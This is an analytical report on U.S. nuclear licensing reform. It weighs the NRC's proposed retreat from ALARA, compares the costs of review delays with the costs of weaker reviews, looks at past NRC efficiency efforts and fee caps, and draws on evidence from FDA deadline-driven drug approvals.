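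The NRC's case against ALARA is about how the rule works in practice. The agency says inspectors and companies came to expect every available reduction in dose "without a reasonable stopping point". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports the industry's complaint that "reasonable" is subjective. There is a benchmark, though, and the American Institute of Physics reports $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable threshold, or about $10 million per life saved, assuming 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. The NRC says companies generally set their own benchmarks well above its figure. That does not show the rule made them do so, since a plant may also want low doses to reassure its workers and neighbors.

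The proposal would require specific protective measures as doses rise. The NRC's examples are training at 100 millirem a year and individual monitoring at 500. A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the worker's five-year average stayed below the limit. The constraint on radioactive releases from a plant would rise from 10 to 25 millirem a year, which the NRC estimates would raise the 70-year risk of fatal cancer from 0.04 to 0.09 percent. A company could ask for a higher level, below 100 millirem, if it showed that meeting 25 was not worth the cost.

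NRC chairman Ho Nieh defends the proposal by saying that the dose limits stay the same. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) that the agency confirmed the science and weakened the protection anyway. The critics have the stronger argument on this point. Under the linear model, a worker who received the limit of 5 rem a year for 40 years would have an extra 10 percent chance of fatal cancer. American reactor workers with measurable doses average only about 0.1 rem a year, so their safety does not come from the limit itself. It is less clear that doses would rise without ALARA, since many companies will probably keep their present programs.

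Two health physicists who spoke to Nuclear News had mixed views. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University supports the graded approach but thinks monitoring should start at 100 millirem, and does not see how the NRC can relax the annual limit without considering lifetime exposure. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agrees that people have misinterpreted ALARA, but calls the projected savings "quite small". The NRC expects the industry as a whole to save $9.53 million a year, not counting benefits it could not quantify. That is about half the new fee cap for a single construction permit. Nieh told reporters that clearer requirements could help companies designing small reactors move faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

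The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Energy Department had already abandoned ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, citing economic and operational burdens among its reasons. The NRC took comments on its own version until August 31. The dispute over ALARA has little to do with how long a license review takes.

### One year of delay against a weaker review

The strongest argument for speed is that caution also kills people when a late reactor leaves a gas or coal plant running. A rough calculation shows when this is true. It assumes that:

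- The reactor produces 1,000 megawatts and runs 90 percent of the time, which gives 7.9 TWh a year.
- A slower review delays it by one year, and gas or coal plants supply all of the missing electricity at the death rates in the table above.
- After a full review, its large release frequency is 1 in a million per year. After a weaker review it is ten times that, for all 60 years of operation.
- A large release kills 10,000 people, mostly through later cancers. The World Health Organization and its partners estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed by Chernobyl, and the higher estimate above was 27,000.

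The delay then costs 7.9 × 2.8 = 22 lives if gas fills the gap and 194 if coal does. If *f* is the original release frequency and *D* the deaths per release, the weaker review costs

(10*f* − *f*) × 60 × *D* = 540*fD*,

which is 5.4 lives. The faster license wins, by a factor of four against gas and 36 against coal.

The tenfold increase is invented, because nobody has measured how a weaker review affects accident frequency. The other two inputs on the nuclear side are also uncertain, and the table shows how expected deaths change with them.

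| Large release frequency after a full review | 2,000 deaths per release | 10,000 deaths | 30,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.1 | 5.4 | 16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11 | 54 | 162 |

Faster licensing comes out ahead in every cell of the comparison with coal. It comes out behind in two cells of the comparison with gas, both for a reactor that started out no better than the NRC's goal for existing plants.

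The result depends more on what replaces the reactor. If wind and solar fill the gap, the delay causes less than one death. The coal figure is also out of date for the United States, where plants now have much better pollution controls. Henneman and colleagues, in a 2023 paper in *Science*, attributed about 1,600 deaths to American coal plants in 2020, or roughly 2 per TWh. At that rate, a year of coal causes 16 deaths, not 194. If the European gas figure is too high by the same proportion, a year of gas causes about two deaths, and the careful review is the safer choice.

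Including climate change has the opposite effect. Bressler estimated in 2021 that, on a high-emissions path, every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide causes one extra death by 2100. Burning gas for a year in this example emits about 3.2 million tonnes, which would add around 700 deaths and outweigh every other effect. The estimate depends heavily on how hot the world gets and how well people adapt.

A reactor that starts a year late can close a year later, so the delay doesn't reduce its total output. The harm from the delay is the difference in pollution between the power plants the reactor would replace now and those it would replace 60 years from now, which will probably be cleaner but may still pollute.

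The comparison depends on how many reactors a delay holds up, especially for companies that want to build many identical ones. If 50 reactors share a design, they also share any flaw the first review missed. A weaker review therefore raises the risk of all 50, while a delay to that review may hold up only the first. In that case, the expected deaths from the weaker review are 270, more than from a year of coal power even at the old European rate. If the delay holds up all 50, the expected deaths from the delay and from the weaker review grow by the same factor, and the faster review again leads to fewer deaths.

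The NRC could not license a reactor based on this calculation anyway, because the law requires it to ensure adequate protection first, even for a reactor that would replace a coal plant, though Congress could change that requirement.

### What the risk estimates leave out

Critics of faster licensing reasonably object that the calculation treats the release frequency as known. For a new design, the company seeking the license supplies that number, and much of the review involves deciding whether to believe it.

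NuScale's design shows why a low risk estimate may not justify a lighter review. With an estimated risk of 3 in 10 billion, it was on paper among the safest reactors ever proposed. In 2020, late in the review, the company had to add flow holes inside the reactor because water low in boron, an element that slows the nuclear reaction, could have built up after some accidents and then entered the core. Reviewers and the company's own engineers found this problem through careful questioning, not from the risk estimate.

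Estimates that low can't be taken at face value, because the analysis itself may be wrong, and for a very safe design nearly all of the risk comes from that possibility. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that analysts missed something serious, and that the true core damage frequency would then be 1 in 10,000. This alone adds 1 in 10 million to the expected frequency, more than 300 times the official estimate.

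This also makes the tenfold increase in the example more plausible. If a badly flawed reactor has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a large release, a weaker review would produce that increase just by letting through one such design in 100 instead of one in 1,000.

Analysts have known about the problem since risk assessment was new. The NRC's first big risk study, the Rasmussen report of 1975, concluded that reactor accidents were less likely and less harmful than fires, plane crashes and other disasters. Longstreth and colleagues recount that the agency later withdrew its approval of the summary containing this claim, although the report had correctly identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island. Congress's auditors welcomed risk assessment but warned the NRC against making it the sole or main basis for decisions. Apostolakis, who defends the method, says that it only organizes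 what experts currently know and does not predict the future.

An accident can also shut down reactors that had nothing to do with it. Japan closed its whole fleet after Fukushima, and Germany sped up its nuclear exit. Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the German phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from coal pollution.

American reactors generate about 780 TWh a year. If a large release closed them all for five years and gas replaced their power, the gas plants would kill about 11,000 people, slightly more than the release itself. In the example, expected deaths from a weaker review would rise from 5.4 to about 11, still fewer than the 22 from a year's delay. If coal supplied a quarter of the replacement power, the weaker review and the delay would cause roughly equal numbers of expected deaths. But a complete shutdown is a severe assumption. After Three Mile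 Island, the NRC stopped issuing operating licenses for less than a year, and most existing plants kept running.

### Whether licensing stopped construction

The example also assumes that a faster license means an earlier reactor. For that to be true, licensing must be what holds projects up.

According to the order, the NRC is to blame for the fact that only two reactors authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation, compared with 133 completed reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978. Edwin Lyman, a physicist who works on nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes the decline to the industry's economics. He argues that reactors cost too much and companies build them badly, and that weaker rules would not fix either problem.

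For large reactors, the record mostly supports Lyman. Utilities had cut back orders before Three Mile Island. Of the eight sites with combined licenses, only Vogtle has produced working reactors. Natural gas cost nearly $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 and less than $3 in 2012, so most of the other owners had no reason to build. Summer's owners abandoned construction in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

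Vogtle's first new reactor entered service more than 11 years after the NRC issued the license, about three times as long as the review had taken. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Pathways for New Nuclear Development* (2025), Stephen Kuczynski, who ran the utility's nuclear subsidiary as the project was finished, blamed the project's problems on inexperienced managers, a design that fell behind construction, and suppliers new to nuclear work that failed to deliver. Vogtle's second new unit went much faster than its first, under the same regulator. New reactors in France and Finland had similar trouble and took well over a decade to build.

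Regulation may still be partly responsible, because safety rules also affect how a plant is built. At the same workshop, Abdalla Abou-Jaoude of Idaho National Laboratory said that some nuclear codes and standards are inefficient or unrealistic, and cited the aircraft impact rules as one constraint on construction. Changing the rules during construction can be especially expensive. Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania went from construction permit to operating license in six years. Its twin, Beaver Valley 2, got its permit in 1974, was still under construction when the NRC tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and didn't get its operating license until 1987. Weak demand for electricity also slowed many projects in those years, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the NRC.

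An 18-month deadline would not have helped with any of this. A more relevant part of the order directs the NRC to set strict conditions on when it can require design changes after construction has begun.

Reformers answer that slow reviews also deter companies from proposing projects, an effect the record can't show. The effect is surely real, but it doesn't seem to have been decisive for large utilities in the late 2000s. They applied in large numbers when gas was expensive and Congress was offering subsidies, even though the licensing process was largely untested and the deadlines were still many years away.

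The argument for faster licensing is stronger for startups developing small reactors, which have no income from other plants while they wait. A utility considering another AP1000 has less to gain, because the NRC has already certified that design. Getting a license a year early also saves no lives if the utility still can't afford to start building.

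## Time saved before the 2025 deadlines

The NRC had been trying to speed up its work for more than 25 years before Trump ordered it to decide applications within 18 months. If those efforts were already succeeding, a fixed deadline adds less than its supporters claim. Reviews did get faster, sometimes by a lot. But the NRC usually measured its progress against its own plans, and its figures cover time and cost, not how many errors its reviewers caught.

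### The budget threat of 1998

In the 1990s, utilities complained that NRC inspectors wasted time on trivial violations. The NRC told senators in July 1998 that Congress's auditors and the Union of Concerned Scientists were complaining that it was too lax. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, whose subcommittee set the agency's budget, sided with the utilities. According to Longstreth and colleagues, he threatened to cut that budget by a third unless the NRC based its oversight on risk.

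The agency's chair, Shirley Jackson, warned in her *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998) that the proposal would eliminate more than 700 of 2,934 staff, including nearly 40 percent of those working on reactor safety. She argued that it would leave too few people to carry out the reforms the senators wanted. The NRC ended up shrinking much less, as it planned to cut 175 positions, about 6 percent, between fiscal 1998 and 2000. Jackson gave the staff a long list of reforms with deadlines.

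The best known of these is the Reactor Oversight Process, which the NRC tested at eight reactors and extended to nearly all the others in April 2000. Inspectors rate each problem they find by how much it adds to the risk of an accident, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. Plants also report indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. Plants with worse results get more inspections. The process replaced a system that utilities considered subjective, and both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists praised the new approach.

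The process covers plants already running, so it did not directly help license reviews. But the NRC was also working through a backlog of requests from those plants, mostly to change their licenses, and it described its progress in an August 2000 report to Congress.

| | Fiscal 1998 | Fiscal 1999 | First eight months of fiscal 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests completed | 1,425 | 1,727 | 1,043 |
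| Requests waiting at the end | 1,113 | 857 | 869 |
| Share of those more than a year old | 34 percent | 14 percent | 11 percent |

In one year the NRC completed 21 percent more requests with slightly fewer staff. After that the backlog stopped shrinking, still well above the goal of 750.

Better organization explains some of the improvement. For casks that hold spent fuel, the NRC gave each application its own team and a strict schedule, and allowed at most two rounds of written questions. If reviewers needed more, they stopped work until an industry group vouched for the application. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2001), the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' record of a March 2000 hearing, the agency said that well-prepared applications were getting through the technical review in 13 months, about a year less than earlier estimates. That comparison does not use the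 times of completed reviews, and it leaves out poorly prepared applications.

The first license renewal, for Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, also went faster than planned, but mostly because the NRC held no hearing. The agency had aimed to finish in 30 to 36 months, or 25 without a hearing. It rejected the only hearing request and issued the renewed licenses after 23 months.

The NRC clearly did less enforcement in fiscal 1999. It formally cited plants for 211 minor violations, down from 1,307 the year before. It recorded another 1,249 without a citation, up slightly from 1,133, so the total fell by 40 percent. Plants can't have improved that quickly. The NRC had decided to put less effort into low-level violations, which is harmless if they are only paperwork problems, but not if they are early signs of a badly run plant.

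That question came up again in March 2002, when corrosion was found to have eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio. The corrosion had taken years to develop, so the old oversight system had probably missed its beginnings too. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) concluded that oversight had improved since 2000 but that the NRC was slow to improve at spotting early signs of decline. About 97 percent of the more than 4,000 inspection findings from 2001 to 2005 were green.

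People still disagree about how much of the reform was due to Domenici. In the NRC's *High-Level Waste Testimony* (1999), Jackson credited the Senate's July 1998 hearing with speeding up "changes already underway". In *Near Death*, the agency's historian, Wellock, counts an earlier rule on plant maintenance among the steps that led to the new oversight process. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives a much harsher account, in which Domenici demanded that Jackson go easier on the industry and Jackson promptly did. The direction of the reform seems to have been set before Domenici's threat, but the pace picked up noticeably after it. Unlike the 2025 order, the threat put the agency's whole budget at risk without setting a deadline for any particular application.

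### One license instead of two

The combined license was supposed to save time by removing the second review. In that review, a utility that had already spent billions of dollars on a plant could face new demands before the NRC let the plant operate.

But the license also fixes much of the design in detail, and a builder must get the NRC's approval before departing from those details. Vogtle, the first plant to go through the whole process, needed about 180 amendments during construction, though counts vary with the date and what they include. The Breakthrough Institute's *What the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Got Right at Vogtle 3* reports that the project had reached amendment number 189 with months of work left. In the presentation *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*, Roberts, one of the project's managers, counted 215 approvals, including exemptions, between 2012 and 2022,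 or about 20 a year.

Many of the changes had little to do with the regulator. According to Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan*, the designers and their customers had started a list of mistakes and construction difficulties before the NRC certified the design, and didn't foresee the trouble this would cause once they had a license. The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for faster licensing, also concedes that the NRC isn't to blame for every setback. In a 2013 self-assessment, the NRC called its handling of amendment requests timely, but it had no equivalent review from the companies for comparison.

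Much of the NRC's work moved from the license review to the construction site. Its inspections of the two new Vogtle reactors had taken 143,000 hours by mid-2022, 60 percent more than the average review of a combined license. Some of those inspections would have been necessary under any kind of license. The number of checks that the first of these reactors had to pass before it could operate fell from 875 to 398 during construction. Merging duplicate checks doesn't reduce safety assurance, but dropping checks might, and the totals don't distinguish merged checks from dropped ones.

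The license also took longer than the two to two and a half years first estimated. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance blames the delay largely on the unfinished AP1000 design.

A combined license should save much more time on the next plant of the same type, because the builder can start from the corrected design and won't need most of those amendments. Longstreth and colleagues consider a combined license a poor fit for a new design. Developers of new designs have been returning to the two-step route, where regulators issue a construction permit quickly and leave some of the checking for the operating license.

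### Project Aim and the published schedules

Between 2005 and 2010, the NRC expanded from about 3,100 staff to more than 4,000 to prepare for many new reactors. When most of them did not materialize, the agency began a reorganization in 2014 called Project Aim. Its leaders wanted a smaller agency that could adapt faster, and the commissioners approved most of the project team's recommendations. Longstreth and colleagues describe these goals but give no figure for time saved on reviews. Even a large fall in costs would be hard to interpret, since the NRC was cutting back in response to a smaller workload.

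The milestone schedules that Congress required in 2019 were at first too long to speed up reviews of new reactors. In May 2024, the NRC planned a 27-month review for TerraPower's construction permit in Wyoming, well under the 36 months that the milestone allowed.

The evidence is better for changes to existing licenses because there are many of them. Until fiscal 2024, the NRC had the same one-year target for most requests, whether easy or hard. It then began to set a date for each request based on how long similar requests had taken. Kock and Bowman give results by type of request for 2023 to 2025.

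| Type of request | Reduction in time | Reduction in staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard changes, streamlined process | 9 percent | 11 percent |
| Most other standard changes | 18 percent | 52 percent |
| Changes specific to one plant | 15 percent | 18 percent |
| Relief from engineering codes | 8 percent | 11 percent |

The NRC presented these figures at a workshop on May 22, 2025, the day before Trump signed his order, so the order can't be the reason for them.

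It's less clear what reviewers did differently. The first-year totals mentioned earlier suggested that the NRC had mainly cut waiting, but in this table staff hours fell more than elapsed time in every row. The 52 percent drop for standard changes has an innocent explanation, because the NRC has already approved these changes in general form and the reviewer only has to check that they suit the plant. Reviewers can't take that shortcut with changes specific to one plant, so the 18 percent drop there could mean better-organized work, easier requests or less thorough checking.

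Kock and Bowman acknowledge that, for several types of request, the NRC lacked the tools to consistently record the data its new performance indicators require. They also found that the agency's estimates of time and effort were still somewhat padded. The padding matters for new reactors because the NRC's main evidence of success there is that it beat its own estimates.

### The Hermes reactors and NuScale's second design

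Starting in 2023, the NRC finished several new-reactor reviews early. Kairos Power's Hermes is a small test reactor in Tennessee, cooled by molten salt instead of water, and Hermes 2 is a pair of similar reactors next to it. Abilene Christian University in Texas plans a research reactor that also uses molten salt. NuScale's second design is a more powerful version of the small water-cooled reactor the NRC had already certified. The NRC lists the following results for the safety reviews.

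| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Resources below estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 21 | 18 | 6 percent |
| Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 | 43 percent |
| Abilene Christian University | 22 | 21 | 13 percent |
| NuScale's second design | 24 | 22 | 8 percent |

Kock and Bowman attribute the agency's recent results on advanced reactors to several changes. A dedicated core team handles each application, and reviewers rely more on audits and less on formal requests for information. They also start talking to the company and the ACRS earlier. These changes all improve organization, at least in principle, although the early talks also move some work to a period the table doesn't cover.

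Hermes is the best test of these methods because the NRC had never licensed a reactor like it. An eighteen-month review is impressive for a new technology, but a test reactor contains far less radioactive material than a power plant, so there is less to analyze. No earlier review is similar enough to show how long Hermes would have taken under the old methods.

The Hermes 2 review took eight months less than the Hermes review, mostly because the two projects were so similar. The NRC granted exemptions from its own rules so it could rely on environmental information from the first review. The mandatory hearing also got shorter, from about four months to ten weeks, after the commission decided in 2024 to conduct most such hearings in writing. The same company was applying to the same regulator for nearly the same reactor, so this is the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison,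 but it mainly measures the value of repetition. The review also came in 43 percent under the estimate, which suggests that the NRC had overestimated how much work a repeat would need.

NuScale's second design also benefited because the NRC staff already knew how it worked from reviewing the first. That first review had taken about three and a half years to reach a final safety evaluation. The staff couldn't simply copy their earlier findings, because the second design had more powerful reactors. The NRC finished the second review at the end of May 2025, within a week of Trump's order, so the order came too late to have made much difference.

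The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's estimate that better methods save up to eight months on a construction permit is less solid than these results because it compares planned schedules rather than finished reviews. The original plan for TerraPower left nine months between a nearly final safety evaluation and the final one. The plan for the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River reactor left one month, a difference of eight. Under the shorter plan, managers and the ACRS would examine the safety case while the staff was still finishing it, instead of afterward. The alliance called the schedule "aspirational" in October 2025 because the NRC had not yet approved any of the permits.

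The estimate also covers more than the period before the deadlines. TerraPower's schedule had by then shrunk from 27 months to 19. The alliance says Trump's order drove the change, although parallel reviews made it possible. The Clinch River project had other advantages, including an approved site and help from Canada's regulator, which had already studied the reactor. Those should mostly shorten the earlier stages, so the alliance is probably right that the eight months saved at the end come from working in parallel.

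Parallel work carries some risk. If the ACRS finds a serious problem when the staff has a month left, the staff must either solve it quickly or miss the date. With nine months, the staff would have had time to redo an analysis.

### Whether the NRC needed a deadline

Reformers have good reasons to doubt that the NRC would have become fast enough on its own. At the 1998 hearing, Joe Colvin, who led the Nuclear Energy Institute, described nearly 20 years of failed attempts at reform. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules suited to advanced reactors, and the result, Part 53, took until 2026. By the early 2020s, according to Longstreth and colleagues, both the industry and Congress felt that the 2019 law had not done enough. Few of the improvements were purely voluntary. The NRC's burst of activity after 1998 followed a threat to its budget, and the milestone schedules exist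 because Congress demanded them.

The evidence also supports the opposing claim that the NRC was already getting faster. Routine requests were taking less time, and four new-reactor reviews in a row finished ahead of schedule. Even the original 27-month plan for TerraPower, made a year before anyone ordered the NRC to speed up further, was halfway between the old 36-month limit and the new 18-month one.

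Neither side can say how much of the time saved came from better methods, because the NRC never kept a comparison group. It changed its teams, targets and hearings at about the same time, while the applications were also changing. A fair test would have been easy, at least for license amendments. The NRC handles well over a hundred a year, so it could have used the new methods on a random half and compared the two halves on time taken and errors found.

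The second half of that comparison is missing in every case. The indicators Kock and Bowman describe track whether reviewers meet their dates and stay within their hours. A reviewer who overlooks a flaw and finishes early scores well on both. Nothing in these results suggests that reviewers often overlooked flaws, but the results would look much the same if they had.

On balance, the NRC had shown that it could speed up its reviews of routine requests and repeat designs without a hard deadline. The reformers' case is stronger for new kinds of commercial power plants, because the NRC had not yet used its new methods to complete a construction permit review for one when the order arrived.

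## How a deadline changes the way reviewers work

Reviewers under a deadline have at least seven ways to finish sooner. Some keep the scrutiny intact, but others can reduce it unnoticed. Nobody has measured how deadlines affect reactor reviews, so the best evidence comes from drug regulators and patent offices.

### Ways to finish sooner

The approach the NRC promotes most is to spend the available hours on the largest risks. In principle, this can make a short review better than a long one. Suppose an application covers two topics, with an 8 percent chance of a serious flaw in one and a 1 percent chance in the other. Suppose also that every 1,000 hours of work on a topic halves the chance that a flaw there gets through:

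chance of a missed flaw = *p* × 2^(−hours/1,000),

where *p* is the chance that the flaw exists. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever extra hours on a topic bring less and less.

| Review plan | Hours on the riskier topic | Hours on the other topic | Missed flaws per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long review, equal attention | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2.3 |
| Short review, equal attention | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3.2 |
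| Short review, correct ranking | 3,000 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Short review, wrong ranking | 0 | 3,000 | 8.1 |

Reviewers with the correct ranking miss fewer flaws in 3,000 hours than they would in 4,000 hours without one, but with the wrong ranking they miss more than three times as many. For a new design, much of the ranking depends on the applicant's own risk assessment, and a design can have a real flaw despite a very low risk estimate, as NuScale's boron problem showed.

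Running steps in parallel shortens a review without reducing the hours spent on it, so it preserves scrutiny as long as the NRC has enough staff. Twenty people can do in 18 months what ten would do in three years. If five applications need the same earthquake specialist in the same month, that specialist has to delay some of them or spend less time on each.

The effect of asking fewer formal questions is harder to judge. A reviewer may learn more from a day's audit than from months of letters, but formal questions and their answers normally go on the public record, while much of what reviewers read during an audit stays with the company. When the number of questions falls, outsiders therefore have less evidence to tell whether the staff found a better way to get answers or stopped asking.

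On the two-step route, reviewers can also postpone an issue to the operating license. This is often sensible, since nobody can fully analyze a pump the company hasn't chosen. The caps already allow about a third more hours for the operating license than for the construction permit. Postponement does more harm when the answer could require changes to something the company will have built by then. In 1956, the NRC's predecessor gave the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit a construction permit. Longstreth and colleagues recount that the ACRS had found too little information to conclude that the plant could run safely. A cooling problem later melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, without releasing radiation. It isn't clear that a longer review before construction would have prevented this.

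The order limits design changes during construction, which makes it riskier to put off questions. A reviewer who does so in the first review may find it harder to insist on a fix before the second.

Reviewers can also turn an open question into a license condition, a requirement the company must meet after it gets the license. A condition that forbids loading fuel until a valve passes a specified test is much more useful than one that only requires a report by a certain date, because a failed test keeps the plant from loading fuel. Conditions also move some of the checking past the final decision, when the fee cap no longer applies.

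Refusing a weak application at the start should improve scrutiny, because specialists don't waste hours working out what the company meant. But the same power lets an agency decide when its deadline starts to run. Environmental reviews have a similar weakness. In 2023, Congress gave agencies two years to complete a full environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, but the time runs from steps that the agencies take, such as publishing a notice that they intend to prepare the statement. An office without enough staff can hold back the notice until it has people free. It then meets the deadline, but the applicant waits just as long. Review times that start with the notice can't show whether this happened. Likewise, the time from the NRC's acceptance of an application to its decision leaves out how long the company waited for acceptance.

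The last method is to move work to the period before the company applies. The NRC left early talks out of the fee caps, arguing that these talks need flexibility and will lead to lower caps later. If the staff spend 10,000 hours on an advanced reactor before the application instead of after it, the developer still pays $1.54 million, but the official review looks shorter and cheaper. Safety may well benefit, because a designer can fix a problem more easily before the design is final. But reviewers who have spent two years advising a company may find it harder to reject its application.

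The president's order would move some of this work out of the agency. If the Energy Department or the military has tested a design and shown that it functions safely, the order limits the NRC to reviewing risks that come from the new use, according to the Federal Register text. This avoids repeating work if the other department examined the same hazards. However, a short test run at a remote site gives little information about 40 years of operation near a town.

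An outsider usually can't see how carefully a reviewer read a calculation, but each method leaves some evidence.

| Method | Encouraging sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on the largest risks | Staff explain the ranking and spot-check low-ranked topics | Staff adopt the applicant's ranking unchanged |
| Parallel steps | Late comments from the ACRS still lead to changes | The ACRS comments when the staff can no longer act on them |
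| Fewer questions | The safety evaluation contains the staff's own reasoning and calculations | Its wording closely follows the application |
| Postponed issues | The permit lists them, and the design can still change | The company builds the affected parts before the staff decide |
| License conditions | A pass-or-fail test comes before the hazard | The company only has to submit a report |
| Refusing weak applications | The NRC publishes filing dates and its reasons for refusing | The gap between filing and acceptance grows without explanation |
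| Early talks | The NRC reports the hours spent before and after filing together | Only the hours after acceptance appear in its results |

The NRC's quarterly reports to Congress already cover both formal requests for information and the quicker requests for confirmation, so a reader can at least check whether one is replacing the other.

### What the fee caps add

When the NRC accepts an application, it tailors the fee cap to factors such as the technology, the complexity of the design and the quality of the early talks. It also tailors the cap for applications it accepted before October 1, 2026.

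At that point, the staff have not yet looked for problems that could lengthen the review. The NRC answers that it has been estimating hours for years. Its recent estimates for new reactors were 6 to 43 percent too high, which left reviewers some spare hours for unexpected problems, and tailored caps are meant to remove those spare hours.

The category ceilings are also somewhat optimistic. The NRC started with the cost of past reviews, adjusted for inflation, and removed outliers such as reviews in which the applicant had not been diligent. It then reduced the result to reflect savings it expects from recent reforms. Every two years it will review the hours and contract costs behind the ceilings. If reviewers finish under a ceiling because they checked less, their low hours will become part of the data for the next one, and the ceilings could keep falling.

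The NRC can raise a fee cap only for applicant failure, which includes an applicant's own request for a pause. It rejected a commenter's request for other grounds, saying that applicants should not pay for extra work they did not cause. This is fair to applicants, but it also gives a manager whose review is running over a reason to blame the applicant. An applicant who disagrees with a cap has 45 days from the NRC's letter to dispute it.

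If a review reaches the cap on billable hours with questions still unresolved, the NRC must finish it at its own expense. If a difficult question took 5,000 hours beyond the cap, the agency would give up $1.7 million in fees at the ordinary rate, or $770,000 at the advanced reactor rate. In practice, taxpayers cover the difference. The NRC points out that the law requires it to recover its budget only as far as practicable and excludes some activities, which came to $152.6 million in fiscal 2026. The $1.7 million would be about 1 percent of that. If the agency later adopts fixed deadlines, it will also stop billing when a deadline passes, even if the applicant has not reached the cap.

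Reviewers are therefore still paid when a review overruns, and the cap works mainly by making the overrun visible to managers, who follow hours and dates on dashboards and in quarterly performance reviews. The agency also planned to introduce new performance measures for its rank-and-file staff on October 1, the day the caps took effect. If those measures reward punctuality but not finding errors, they could matter more to a reviewer than the cap.

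Some commenters on the rule feared that staff would avoid work that might exceed a fee cap, and that applicants would delay the review. An applicant who has reached the cap does get further review for free, but a company waiting to build still loses money each month. The NRC disagreed with both concerns and predicted that caps would push staff to find important safety issues early. That may happen, but the agency offered no evidence from an earlier program.

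Even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance asked the NRC to leave the caps out of the rule. It shared the aim of greater efficiency but did not believe that caps would achieve it. According to the GAO, the NRC noted that caps may also encourage plant owners to file more requests and new companies to apply. Unless the number of reviewers grew too, they would have less time for each application.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

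The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under deadlines since 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs on time. The deadline was six months for urgently needed drugs and 12 months for most others, shortened to ten months from 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

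In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn of Harvard published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. They found that 14 percent of these drugs, compared with 3 percent of other drugs, later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug label.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA drug official, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had left out many too. The corrected figures appeared in July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*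 gives them as 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others.

The correction reduced the ratio from almost five to three, leaving about 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The remaining difference in rates would rarely arise by chance. But if four of the 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent, and chance could easily explain the gap. With so few cases, a dispute over a few approval dates or warnings affects the whole result.

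Throckmorton's objection raises a further problem, because only 28 percent of the drugs in the corrected study count as near a deadline. The two sides were probably measuring from different dates. When the FDA sends an application back and the company resubmits it, the agency gets a new deadline. If the researchers counted only from the first submission, some approvals they treated as unhurried may also have come right before a deadline. Those drugs would also have had a second review, which could itself make them safer.

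Four years later, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* and first showed that the deadlines changed when the FDA acted. For urgently needed drugs still under review, the likelihood of approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly 12-fold by the eighth. Before the deadlines, the sixth month had been unusually slow for approvals.

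They then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, counting approvals in the last two months before a deadline as rushed. They adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, how new the drug was and when the company applied.

| Later event | Odds for rushed drugs compared with others | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Black box warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
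| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| Some dosage forms discontinued | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors. They are wide, so even if the effect is real, its size is very uncertain.

The researchers suspect the damage happens at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff worried that they were rushing to finish drug labels. Drugs approved under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an outside advisory committee. This matters for reactors because the order also cuts back the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS).

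FDA economists again rejected the result. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the 2012 study contained several clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting the data and including those differences, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Both sides had a stake in the result, since the economists worked for the agency whose decisions were in question and Carpenter was defending his earlier work. The evidence that the formal FDA deadlines caused harm is suggestive, but weaker than people who cite only the 2008 study usually imply.

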